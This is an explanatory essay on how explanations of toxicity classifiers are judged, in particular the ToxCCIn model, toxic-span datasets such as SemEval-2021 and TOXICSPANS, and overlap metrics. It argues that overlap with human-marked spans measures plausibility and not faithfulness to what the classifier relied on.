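# Judging explanations of text classifiers: overlap with annotated spans and human preference studies

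## Classifiers, their explanations and two meanings of a good explanation

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, favourable or unfavourable review, toxic or harmless comment. Most modern classifiers give no reasons for their labels, so researchers have developed methods for explaining individual decisions. A popular form of explanation highlights words or sentences in the input as the grounds for the label. Researchers commonly grade such explanations in two ways. One is to measure how much the highlighted words overlap with words that people marked beforehand. The other is to show people two explanations of the same text and ask which is better. Both methods produce a number, but what it means depends on what one wants from an explanation.

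### What a toxicity classifier does, and who wants its grounds

For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity classifier in research was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. The service gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and its users choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score corresponds neither to the severity of a comment nor to the share of annotators who would call it toxic. They also note that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity.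 Someone who wrote that sentence and saw only its high score would not know why it was flagged, but a highlight on "gay" would show them what had gone wrong.

Highlights can also help content moderators. On large platforms, automatic systems remove the posts they flag with high confidence, and trained reviewers judge the rest, along with appeals from users. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations speed up this work. Twenty-five professional moderators at Snapchat judged 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged spans. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" was tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The policy rule had no effect on speed. The tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds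 a post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average, without reducing accuracy. But human annotators had tagged these spans, because the best available model got too many wrong. The study therefore shows that good highlights help moderators judge posts, but it did not test whether moderators benefit from seeing what a classifier relied on.

The user who appeals is in a different position and has some legal backing in the European Union. The Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post. The statement must include the facts and circumstances relied on and any use of automated means. Platforms must also decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. These articles do not require platforms to highlight words. According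 to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions internally, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure covers every kind of content decision, so it is not an error rate for toxicity classifiers.

A moderator has to judge the post, and highlighting the offensive words helps with that even if the classifier relied on something else. But someone contesting an automatic decision needs to know what the classifier based its decision on.

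### Where highlighted words come from

Highlighting starts from word scores, which measure how much each word counts towards the prediction. The words with the highest scores, or all words above some cut-off, become the explanation.

In logistic regression, one of the oldest kinds of classifier, the word scores are part of the calculation. Training gives every word in the vocabulary a weight *w*. To classify a text, the model adds up the weights of the words in it and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

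*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs, *b* is a constant and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The score of a word is its term in the sum, *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Logistic regression is considered interpretable because no further method is needed to extract this score.

Neural networks have no such term. Many do have attention weights, which set how much each word's internal representation counts when the network combines them. These weights can be displayed as a heat map, but Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give a reason for caution. For one scathing film review, a network put much of its attention on "waste". They then constructed different attention weights that favoured "was" and left the rest of the network unchanged. The output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention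 Interpretable?*, likewise found that attention predicts only "noisily" which parts of the input matter to a model. According to the survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may still provide a believable reconstruction of the decision, though not necessarily a true one.

A more direct approach is to remove a word and see how the classifier's output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. The score can be negative, as when one network got better at recognising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" as praise after "bonehead" was erased. Erasing one word at a time works less well when words are redundant. If a post contains two insults, deleting either may change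 little, so both look unimportant.

LIME and SHAP score words by removing them in many combinations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

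*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores words using a rule from game theory. A word's score is the change it makes to the model's output when it joins a set of other words from the text, averaged over all such sets. In a two-word text, the score is the mean of the word's effect by itself and its effect when the other word is already there. The scores and a baseline add up exactly to the model's output. The number of sets doubles with every extra word, so in practice one estimates the average from a sample. For a linear model with independent inputs, each score is the word's weight times the difference between its count and its average count.

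Different methods can rank the importance of words in the same text differently. On a corpus of film reviews, Jain and Wallace found an average rank correlation of about 0.37 (1 would mean identical rankings) between attention weights and a gradient-based measure, which captures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. A method may therefore highlight a word that has little effect on the classifier's output.

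### ToxCCIn: score every token, keep the maximum

One could avoid the choice of method by building the word scores into the classifier. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) tried this in *ToxCCIn*. Their motives were practical, since users can appeal automatic flags to a human and explanations might save moderators time. The design rests on one assumption, that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span.

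The main model, BERT-MT, builds on BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The usual way to turn BERT into a classifier is to add one extra token that stands for the whole text and to compute the label from that token alone. Xiang and colleagues instead compute a toxicity score *s*ᵢ for every token, using the same linear layer each time, and take the highest as the score of the post:

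*s* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

The "MT" in BERT-MT stands for multi-task, because the model is trained on two targets. The first is the label of the post, and training penalises the squared difference between *s* and the label. The second is a set of spans that annotators marked as toxic. This penalty applies to each token and trains the model to give high scores to tokens inside a marked span and low scores to all others. The total loss is λ times the first penalty plus (1 − λ) times the second, with λ set to 0.5 so that both have equal weight. Only some of the posts have marked spans, and the others contribute only to the first penalty.

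Xiang and colleagues decided against attention-based explanations, partly because of the dispute about what attention shows, and compared BERT-MT with logistic regression. The two classifiers combine word scores differently. For example, a post might have three mildly rude words that score 0.4 each and nothing else above zero. BERT-MT gives the post its highest word score, 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5 it does not label the post toxic. Logistic regression adds the weights of the words, so three modest weights can be enough for a toxic label, and a friendly word with a negative weight can lower the total. In BERT-MT, no token can offset another once the tokens have been scored. Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption behind using the maximum has a gap, since sarcasm and metaphor often contain no single toxic span.

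The other difference is that logistic regression gives a word the same weight in every text. The version in ToxCCIn also has weights for pairs of adjacent words, which capture a little context. In BERT-MT the score of a token depends on its neighbours, sometimes in unwelcome ways. The model wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man" and gave "brown" the highest toxicity score, 0.527. When Xiang and colleagues replaced "suspect" with "girl", the score of "brown" fell to 0.334, and with "mom" it fell to 0.141. It rose to 0.717 with "prisoner" and 0.972 with "scammer". "Brown" remained the top-scoring word in every version they tried.

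### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whether a highlight on "brown" is a good explanation of that decision depends on whether "good" means plausible or faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked the field to take this distinction more seriously.

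An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier flags "I am a gay man and you are an idiot" mainly because of the word "gay", but the explanation highlights "idiot". Nearly every reader will find that explanation convincing, although it is false. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a method that would reliably produce such explanations by asking people which words they would rely on themselves, then presenting their answer as the model's. In the appeal scenario, this is the worst outcome because the user would defend the word "idiot" and never learn that the classifier had mainly relied on "gay".

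The reverse also happens, and ToxCCIn gives an example. In a sentence about "the magnificient Doug Ford" (the misspelling is the commenter's), BERT-MT gave the word piece "nt" a score of 0.979, possibly because the same piece is frequent in "ignorant" and "arrogant". Under the maximum rule, that token was enough to flag the post, whatever the other tokens scored. Highlighting "nt" is therefore accurate about the classifier, but no moderator would accept it as a reason. When an explanation looks absurd, as Lyu and colleagues note, either the model works in an absurd way or the explanation misdescribes it, and the highlight alone usually does not show which.

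Faithfulness is the harder of the two to define and assess. It has no agreed formal definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating it as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. They warn against accepting a design as "inherently interpretable" without testing it. That warning applies to BERT-MT, whose structure, according to Xiang and colleagues, "inherently generates explanations of the decision".

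The claim is partly right. The post's score is the score of its top token, so highlighting "brown" correctly shows which token set the result. But the highlight leaves out the adjacent noun, which determined whether the score was above or below 0.5. The user study showed annotators the top three words, but under the maximum rule the second and third scores have no effect on the post's score. In logistic regression, every word with a non-zero weight contributes.

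Xiang and colleagues, however, call a model interpretable if it can produce a set of words that "humans would consider a reasonable justification" for its decision. This is a standard of plausibility, since it depends on whether people accept the words. Plausibility is a defensible aim for a tool that moderators will use, but a classifier could meet this definition without revealing what it relied on.

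ToxCCIn then reports that BERT-MT's highlighted tokens overlap highly with the marked spans, and that human readers preferred its explanations to those of logistic regression. The preference result at least records directly which explanations people find better. Lyu and colleagues argue that agreement with human-marked words, by contrast, can only be evidence of plausibility, unless one assumes that models reason as people do. It may not even be evidence of plausibility, because a person who marks the toxic words in a post has not said which words would justify a classifier's decision about it. It is therefore unclear which of the two properties, if either, overlap with marked spans measures.

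## What annotators mark and how overlap is scored

The meaning of an overlap score depends on the question the annotators answered and how researchers settled disagreements among them. It also depends on the formula, especially for texts in which the annotators could not agree on any span.

### From highlighted comments to gold spans

ToxCCIn took its marked spans from a 2021 competition to build systems that find the toxic words in a comment, part of a yearly series of language technology challenges called SemEval. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen et al., 2021) describes the data. The comments came from Civil Comments, a start-up whose users reviewed each other's comments until it closed in 2017. Crowd workers later rated the comments for toxicity, and about 30,000 were rated toxic by most of their raters.

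The organisers then showed workers comments from this toxic set with the instruction "Extract the toxic word sequences (spans) of the comment below". They explained that most annotators had already judged the comment toxic and that they wanted to know "what parts of the comments are responsible for this". Workers who thought a comment was not toxic, or who would have had to highlight all of it, were told to tick a box and highlight nothing. Workers also sorted each span into a category such as insult or threat, mainly to get them thinking about the task, and the organisers later merged the categories.

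Seven workers were supposed to mark each comment, though some comments in the training data ended up with only two. The characters that a majority of workers marked form the gold span, which the organisers used as the correct answer when scoring each system. Suppose three workers read "you stupid troll". One marks "stupid", one marks "troll" and one marks "stupid troll". Both words get two votes and the space between them gets one, so the gold answer is two separate spans, which none of the three workers marked. If the third worker marks nothing, no character gets more than one vote and the comment has no gold span, although two of the three workers found something toxic in it.

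Most gold spans in the competition data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. Some openly abusive comments have no gold span, such as "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove."

To measure how far the workers agreed, the organisers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of characters on which two workers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had marked as many characters as they did, but at random. The correction is large because toxic spans are short. If two workers each mark five characters of a 100-character comment and their spans do not overlap, they agree on 90 characters. Chance would give 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. If one worker marks "idiot" and the other marks "an idiot" in the same comment, kappa is 0.75. On a first sample of 35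 comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.61, and on later samples of up to 1,000 comments it was always above 0.55.

Much of the same team later released TOXICSPANS, a dataset of about 11,000 comments that shares some material with the competition. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) describe it in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*. Workers were given a broader instruction this time, to highlight anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Three workers marked each comment, and a character counted as toxic if at least two of them highlighted it.

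For the agreement test, five workers marked 87 of these comments. At least half of the original raters had called each comment toxic, but a majority of the new workers considered only 51 of them toxic, and all five agreed on only 31. Kappa for the spans was 0.65 on the 31 unanimous comments, 0.55 on the 51 and 0.48 on all 87. So part of the disagreement over which words to mark is disagreement over whether the comment is toxic.

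About 5,000 of the 11,000 comments in TOXICSPANS have no gold span. In some, the message is hostile but no particular word is, as in "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture." In others, the workers marked different words or did not find the comment toxic. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, put the share in the competition data much lower, at 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments. The two datasets differed in question wording and number of workers, which may explain part of the gap.

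### Other datasets, other questions

In the SemEval question, the label is already settled and the worker looks for its cause in the comment. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) came closer to asking people for their own reasons with *HateXplain*, a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify that label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4.

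These marks are true human rationales, words a person gives in support of a label. However, Mathew and colleagues could not always get the same people to do the labelling and the highlighting, as they had tried to, so some workers were justifying a label that others had chosen. The agreement figure published with the dataset (0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance) is for the labels. Schouten and colleagues point out that there is no such figure for the highlighted words.

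A more recent dataset treats diffuse toxicity in the opposite way to SemEval. For *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) re-annotated comments from several earlier collections, including TOXICSPANS and HateXplain. Three trained students marked individual words or the entire sentence, choosing the entire sentence in a third of the toxic examples. The SemEval workers were told to highlight nothing in such cases. A comment that is toxic as a whole can therefore have an empty gold span in one dataset and a full one in the other, so an explanation that highlights nothing would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

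### What changes the marks

Different people mark different words even when they are asked the same question. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) gave the same ten film reviews to 332 participants, who labelled each review as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported their label. Participants were nearly unanimous about the labels, but their alpha for the highlighted words was only about 0.3, even among those with the same instructions and interface. Under one set of instructions, a quarter of the participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

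The study compared six sets of instructions, including two from earlier research, and found no significant difference in how much people marked. The interface made a much larger difference. The median participant marked 14.2% of the text when they could drag the mouse across several words, but only 5.7% when they had to click each word separately, although they could have marked the same words either way. Participants who could drag tended to mark whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen", while those who could only click tended to stop at "worst movie". A third group, who could only click and whose instructions mentioned "words" instead of "words and phrases", often marked just "worst".

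Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that sufficiently concrete instructions change what workers mark. They used 100 film-review sentences and 100 common-sense questions. Replacing one vague phrase with another, such as asking for words "critical for predicting" the answer instead of words that "support" it, had no clear effect. But when they told workers to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer, the marks were shorter and included fewer function words than under any other instruction. Workers also marked more of the text when the sample annotations they saw had long continuous spans rather than isolated words.

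This also affects the scores of explanation methods. Chiang and Lee report that certain methods do better when the human marks come from particular instructions. With the classifier and the methods unchanged, a method that picks out isolated words will presumably score higher against annotators who had to click, and one that picks out whole phrases will score higher against annotators who could drag.

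The annotators' backgrounds may matter as well. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited people in six groups, defined by two age bands and three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). Participants labelled texts and marked the evidence for their labels. The researchers compared marks only on texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, so that disagreement over the label would not affect the comparison. Even on these texts, the overlap between any two groups' marks ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, where 1 means identical marks. The researchers also extracted explanations from 16 language models and found that these generally agreed best with the marks of older and White annotators, most clearly on the sentiment tasks.

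These figures are weaker evidence about groups than they appear, because each group contributed only one person's marks per text. The differences between groups therefore include ordinary differences between individuals, which Sullivan and colleagues had found to be large. The tasks were sentiment and common-sense questions, so the result may not hold in the same form for toxicity. It does show that the same explanation can get different overlap scores when compared with the marks of two sets of annotators, even if they agree completely on the labels.

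### Four formulas

Researchers score overlap in several ways. Character F1, the SemEval measure, starts from two sets of characters, the highlighted ones *H* and the gold ones *G*. Precision is the share of the highlighted characters that are gold, and recall is the share of the gold characters that the explanation highlights:

*P* = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H*|  and  *R* = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

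*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

One of the competition's test comments reads "Youre an idiot." Its gold span is "idiot", which is five characters long. Suppose an explanation highlights "an idiot", which is eight characters with the space. The highlight includes all five gold characters, so recall is 1 and precision is 5/8. F1 is 2 × 0.625 × 1 / 1.625, or 0.77. A system's overall score is its average F1 over all comments.

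Token F1 uses the same formulas but counts words or word pieces instead of characters. In the example, one of the two highlighted words is gold, which gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two measures differ more when a comment contains several toxic words of unequal length. If the gold words are "ignorant" and "ass", an explanation that highlights only one of them has a token F1 of 0.67, whichever word it is. Its character F1 is 0.84 for "ignorant" and 0.43 for "ass".

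Intersection over union, or IOU, divides the number of tokens that two spans share by the number that at least one of them covers. IOU F1 applies a threshold to this ratio. Mathew and colleagues count a highlighted span as a match if its IOU with some gold span is above 0.5, and calculate precision, recall and F1 from the number of matches. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a text scores 1 if the IOU of all its marked words is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The two versions treat an IOU of exactly 0.5 differently. For example, "an idiot" and "idiot" share one word out of two, so an explanation that differs from the gold span in this way scores 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

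| Highlighted in "Youre an idiot." | Character F1 | Token F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "an idiot" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Youre an idiot" | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "an" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these measures need a definite set of highlighted words, which requires a cut-off for the word scores. Mathew and colleagues highlighted the five highest-scoring words in each post, because their annotators had marked about five on average. That rule would highlight every word of a short comment like "Youre an idiot." The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, doesn't require a fixed cut-off. To compute it, one lowers the cut-off step by step, from including only the top word to including every word, and plots precision against recall. If "idiot" is the only gold word and has the highest score, precision is 1 when recall reaches 1, and the area is 1. If "an"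 ranks first and "idiot" second, precision is only 1/2 when "idiot" is included, and the area is 0.5 by the usual stepwise calculation. AUPRC therefore measures whether the gold words rank above the others, so word scores can have a high AUPRC even when the explanation made from them highlights far too many words.

These measures can give different rankings of how plausible the same classifiers' explanations are. On HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues used LIME to explain a BERT classifier and a CNN-GRU, an older kind of neural network. BERT's explanations scored higher on token F1 (0.468 against 0.385) and AUPRC (0.747 against 0.648), but lower on IOU F1 (0.118 against 0.167).

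### Comments without a gold span

When a comment has no gold span, calculating recall would require dividing by zero, so F1 is undefined. The SemEval organisers therefore added a rule, which TOXICSPANS kept, that a system scores 1 on such a comment if it highlights nothing and 0 if it highlights even one character.

This rule can reasonably be defended because it rewards systems that highlight nothing when no word is at fault, and a highlight in such a comment would mislead a moderator. But a gold span may also be empty because the workers disagreed. If one worker marked "stupid" and another marked "troll", an explanation that highlights "stupid" matches the first worker's judgment exactly and still scores 0.

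The rule also gives credit to systems that do nothing. Let *e* be the share of comments without a gold span, *a* the share of those comments that a system leaves blank, and *b* its average F1 on the comments that do have a gold span. The overall score is

*S* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

A system that never highlights anything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its score is *e*. On TOXICSPANS, this score is about 5,000 / 11,000, or 45%. On the SemEval test set, it is 19.7%, using the count by Schouten and colleagues. The table compares these two values with scores the datasets' creators reported, in percent.

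| System | SemEval test set | TOXICSPANS |
|---|---|---|
| Best system trained on marked spans | 70.8 | 63.0 |
| Word list built from marked spans | 65.0 | 41.0 |
| Never highlights anything | 19.7 | about 45 |
| Highlights at random | 12.2 | 7.3 |

On TOXICSPANS, the blank system scores higher than the word list, even though it finds no toxic words and the list has an average recall of 48.7%. This particular list is crude, since it flags every word that ever occurred inside a toxic span in the training data.

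Under the same formula, a single average can reflect very different performance on comments with gold spans. The winner of the SemEval competition scored 70.83. Its average F1 on comments with gold spans was 64 if it left all the other comments blank, or 88 if it highlighted something in every comment. The true value lies between these, probably in the upper part of the range, because many teams reported that their systems did very badly on comments without gold spans and tagged text anyway.

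### High scores with no prediction to explain

The word list in the SemEval column is the winning team's baseline. It highlights every occurrence of words that appear often inside gold spans in the training data and rarely outside them. It scored 64.98, which is less than six points below the winner and 2.6 below the median of 67.58, but its precision was higher than the winner's.

A word list does not classify comments, so its highlights do not explain a decision. The same is true of the winning system, which combined three BERT-based taggers. Every comment in the competition was already labelled toxic, and the taggers learned from the marked spans which characters to highlight. Someone could present either system's output as the explanation for any toxicity classifier, and the highlights and overlap score would be the same whichever classifier they chose.

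The word list ignores context entirely, but it does so well because most gold spans are common insults. This is also a problem for a more charitable reading, that a system needs a real grasp of toxic language to do well, so a high score at least shows that its highlights are sensible. Context matters more in TOXICSPANS, where the best tagger, a version of BERT pre-trained to predict whole spans, scored 63.0, which is 22 points more than the look-up list. Some of that advantage may come from the tagger leaving comments blank when they have no gold span, and some from the list being crude.

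Tests across datasets suggest that trained taggers partly learn the habits of one group of annotators. Schouten and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the marked spans of one dataset and tested it on the toxic posts of another. On HateXplain, BERT scored 74.9 when trained on HateXplain but only 42.7 when trained on SemEval. On SemEval, it scored 64.4 when trained on SemEval and 25.7 when trained on HateXplain. Published lists of abusive words, not fitted to either dataset, did better than the transferred taggers, scoring up to 47.4 on HateXplain and 46.1 on SemEval. The posts come from different platforms, so changes in vocabulary must account for some of the drop. But the annotators also answered different questions, so a tagger that had learned one group's idea of a span would lose points on the other dataset even if the vocabulary were the same.

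Schouten and colleagues also read samples of the errors in these cross-dataset tests. They considered the gold annotation doubtful in 23.5% of the sampled SemEval errors and 40.9% of the sampled HateXplain errors. A sizeable share of the counted errors may therefore be mistakes in the annotation, or at least points on which careful readers differ.

Span detection is still not easy for large language models, judging by Atil and colleagues' tests on toxic examples from TRuST. SpanBERT, the same type of tagger that did best on TOXICSPANS, reached an F1 of 0.70 after training on their spans. With instructions alone, GPT-4o reached 0.65, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.53 and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, 0.49. Up to six worked examples helped some of these models, but none scored higher than SpanBERT.

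These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and are well behind current ones, so their scores don't show the limit of what language models can do. The scores also reflect how much text a model marks. GPT-4o found most of the gold words but also marked many others (recall 0.79, precision 0.55). Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked less text and missed more than half of the gold words (recall 0.45, precision 0.66). SpanBERT was trained on thousands of examples of where these annotators started and ended their spans. A model working from instructions has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers its F1 even if a moderator would find its highlights good.

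### ToxCCIn's overlap results

Xiang and colleagues tested their models on 8,000 comments, half of them toxic. They used the SemEval metric and treated the non-toxic comments as having no toxic span. Logistic regression, the supposedly interpretable baseline, scored 0.120. BERT-MT, which learned from post labels and marked spans together, scored 0.784. BERT-SP, which has the same architecture but learned only from the marked spans, scored 0.792, so dropping the training on post labels made almost no difference to the overlap score. ELECTRA, another pre-trained network, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.789 with both kinds of training and 0.798 with spans alone.

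The gap between 0.120 and 0.784 looks devastating for logistic regression. Much of it comes from the way the test worked.

Xiang and colleagues explained logistic regression's score for a comment by selecting every feature that pushed it towards toxic, so a word with a tiny positive weight counted as much as a slur. For example, the explanation of "Youre an idiot." would include "an" if its weight were just above zero. In a comment of forty or fifty words, several harmless words are likely to have positive weights by chance, and each one lowers precision. The user study used only each model's top three words.

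The non-toxic comments made this worse, since any highlight on them scores 0 under the SemEval rule. Nearly every comment contains some word with a positive weight in logistic regression, even when the model correctly classifies the comment as harmless, so logistic regression probably scored close to 0 on the non-toxic half of the test set. A system that never highlighted anything would have scored at least 0.50, more than four times as much as logistic regression. BERT-MT was trained to give low scores to all the tokens of a harmless comment, so part of its 0.784 comes from classifying comments as non-toxic rather than from explaining its classifications.

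The non-toxic half cannot account for the whole gap, because BERT-MT's highlights also matched the marked spans better on the toxic comments. Logistic regression averaged at most 0.24 on those comments, which assumes its entire 0.120 came from them. BERT-MT averaged at least 0.57, since the non-toxic comments can have contributed at most 0.50 to its overall score.

But BERT-MT had been trained on exactly this task, using data that included 3,000 toxic comments from the span dataset. Logistic regression was trained only on whole comments and their labels, so it could not learn where annotators start and stop, or that they mark "idiot" and leave out "an". Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to label sequences of words.

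A result from the SemEval competition suggests how much the procedure lowered logistic regression's score. One team applied LIME to a logistic regression classifier, used a cut-off to choose the words, and scored 58.88, according to Pavlopoulos and colleagues. That score is not directly comparable with 0.120 because the training data and test comments were different. Still, logistic regression seems unlikely to be as poor at picking out toxic words as 0.120 implies.

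## The argument that marked spans are not the model's reasons

Xiang and colleagues compared models' explanations by their overlap with annotated spans. They considered this "not sufficient" to evaluate explanations, because nobody had annotated the spans as an "interpretation" of a post's toxicity, so they also ran a user study. Their objection is modest because it concerns the question the annotators answered, and a better question might resolve it. Researchers could ask people to mark the words that justify calling a post toxic, much as HateXplain's annotators did, and compare explanations with those words.

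A stronger objection is that overlap with human marks of any kind cannot show what a classifier relied on. Rewording the instructions would not help, because the annotators know nothing about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg take this position, writing that tests of faithfulness should not involve gold labels provided by people. They argue that one must be able to explain a classifier's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and that human labels bring in people's expectations of what the model should do. Better data could repair the flaws raised by the modest objection, but if the stronger one is correct, overlap would still measure something other than what the classifier relied on.

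### The argument in steps

The stronger objection amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Marked spans record what people find toxic in a text.
2. An explanation of a prediction should name what the classifier relied on.
3. A classifier can reach the same label as people do from other words.
4. So a truthful explanation can have a low overlap score, and a false one can have a high score.

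Take the sentence "I am a gay man and you are an idiot", and suppose that annotators marked "idiot". All four combinations of truth and overlap are then possible:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | The classifier relied on "idiot", and the explanation highlights "idiot" | The classifier relied on "gay", and the explanation highlights "gay" |
| False explanation | The classifier relied on "gay", and the explanation highlights "idiot" | The classifier relied on "gay", and the explanation highlights "man" |

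An explanation is faithful when the words it highlights, *H*, are close to the words the classifier relied on, *R*. Overlap measures how close *H* is to the gold span, *G*, and its formulas have no term for the classifier. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of metrics for explainable AI that covers 362 papers, also see no reason to assume that the model's grounds match the human ones. They note that truthful explanations of an implausible model will get low scores.

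Even a rare mismatch between the marked spans and the model's reasons can make overlap rank explanation methods in the wrong order, so the argument doesn't depend on mismatches being common. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts that each contain one marked insult. It relies on the insult in 90 of them and on a word for an identity in the other 10. A method that always highlights the word the classifier relied on gets an average overlap of 0.90. A method that always highlights the insult gets 1.00, although it is wrong about the 10 posts that would reveal the classifier's bias.

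Explanations of wrong predictions are even harder to judge by overlap. When a classifier flags a harmless comment, the gold span is empty, so every highlight scores 0, whether or not it shows the model's reasons. In ToxCCIn's classification test, BERT-MT flagged about 12% of the non-toxic comments. Explanations would be especially useful for these errors, but overlap cannot grade them. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, a position paper on using human rationales as ground truth, Sen, Samory and colleagues observe that researchers studying overlap tend to ignore wrong predictions.

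### What the annotators were reporting

The premise that spans record what people find toxic fits TOXICSPANS, whose annotators highlighted anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It fits the SemEval data less well, because the organisers asked which parts of a comment were "responsible for" the judgement that it was toxic, which is a question about reasons. Xiang and colleagues say that the spans used in ToxCCIn are not an interpretation of the post's toxicity. This somewhat overstates their case, because those spans come from the SemEval competition, whose organisers had asked for something quite like an interpretation.

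Still, each worker had to work out which words had led other people to call the comment toxic, and those earlier raters may not have been able to say themselves. According to cognitive science research cited in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), people may have no direct access to the processes that shaped their judgements, and they can give convincing reasons for a choice even when someone has secretly manipulated its outcome. A person who marks "idiot" as the reason for their own label may therefore be constructing a justification after the fact.

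Human marks can also give an incomplete account of why a text is objectionable. Sen and colleagues give the example "women are terrible drivers". An annotator who marks only the negative word "terrible" leaves out "women", so the marks don't show the generalisation that makes the sentence sexist. They also note that some annotation projects ask for every word that supports the label, while others ask only for enough words to justify it. An unmarked word may therefore be irrelevant, or the annotator may have left it out because the words already marked were enough.

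*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HateXplain in which the words annotators marked varied with the label they chose. Three people annotated a post that attacked supporters of immigration as "idiot liberal progressives". Two labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "immigration" and "islamic", but not "idiot". The third labelled it only offensive and marked "idiot". One post is weak evidence, but each annotator seems to have marked the reasons for their own label.

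The premise therefore needs to be that marked spans record the grounds people offer for human judgements. This wording also covers the SemEval question and HateXplain's rationales. It does not weaken the argument, which requires only that the marks are not about the classifier, and the annotators of these datasets were judging comments, not a classifier's predictions.

### A report on the classifier or a justification of the label

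One can also argue that an explanation need not show what the classifier relied on. A moderator can use a highlight on "idiot" even if the classifier relied on "gay", and that is enough to meet Xiang and colleagues' definition of interpretability. Pluciński and Klimczak (2021) make a similar point about their own competition entry in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, suggesting that a user may need only the few most toxic words in a comment, not a complete list.

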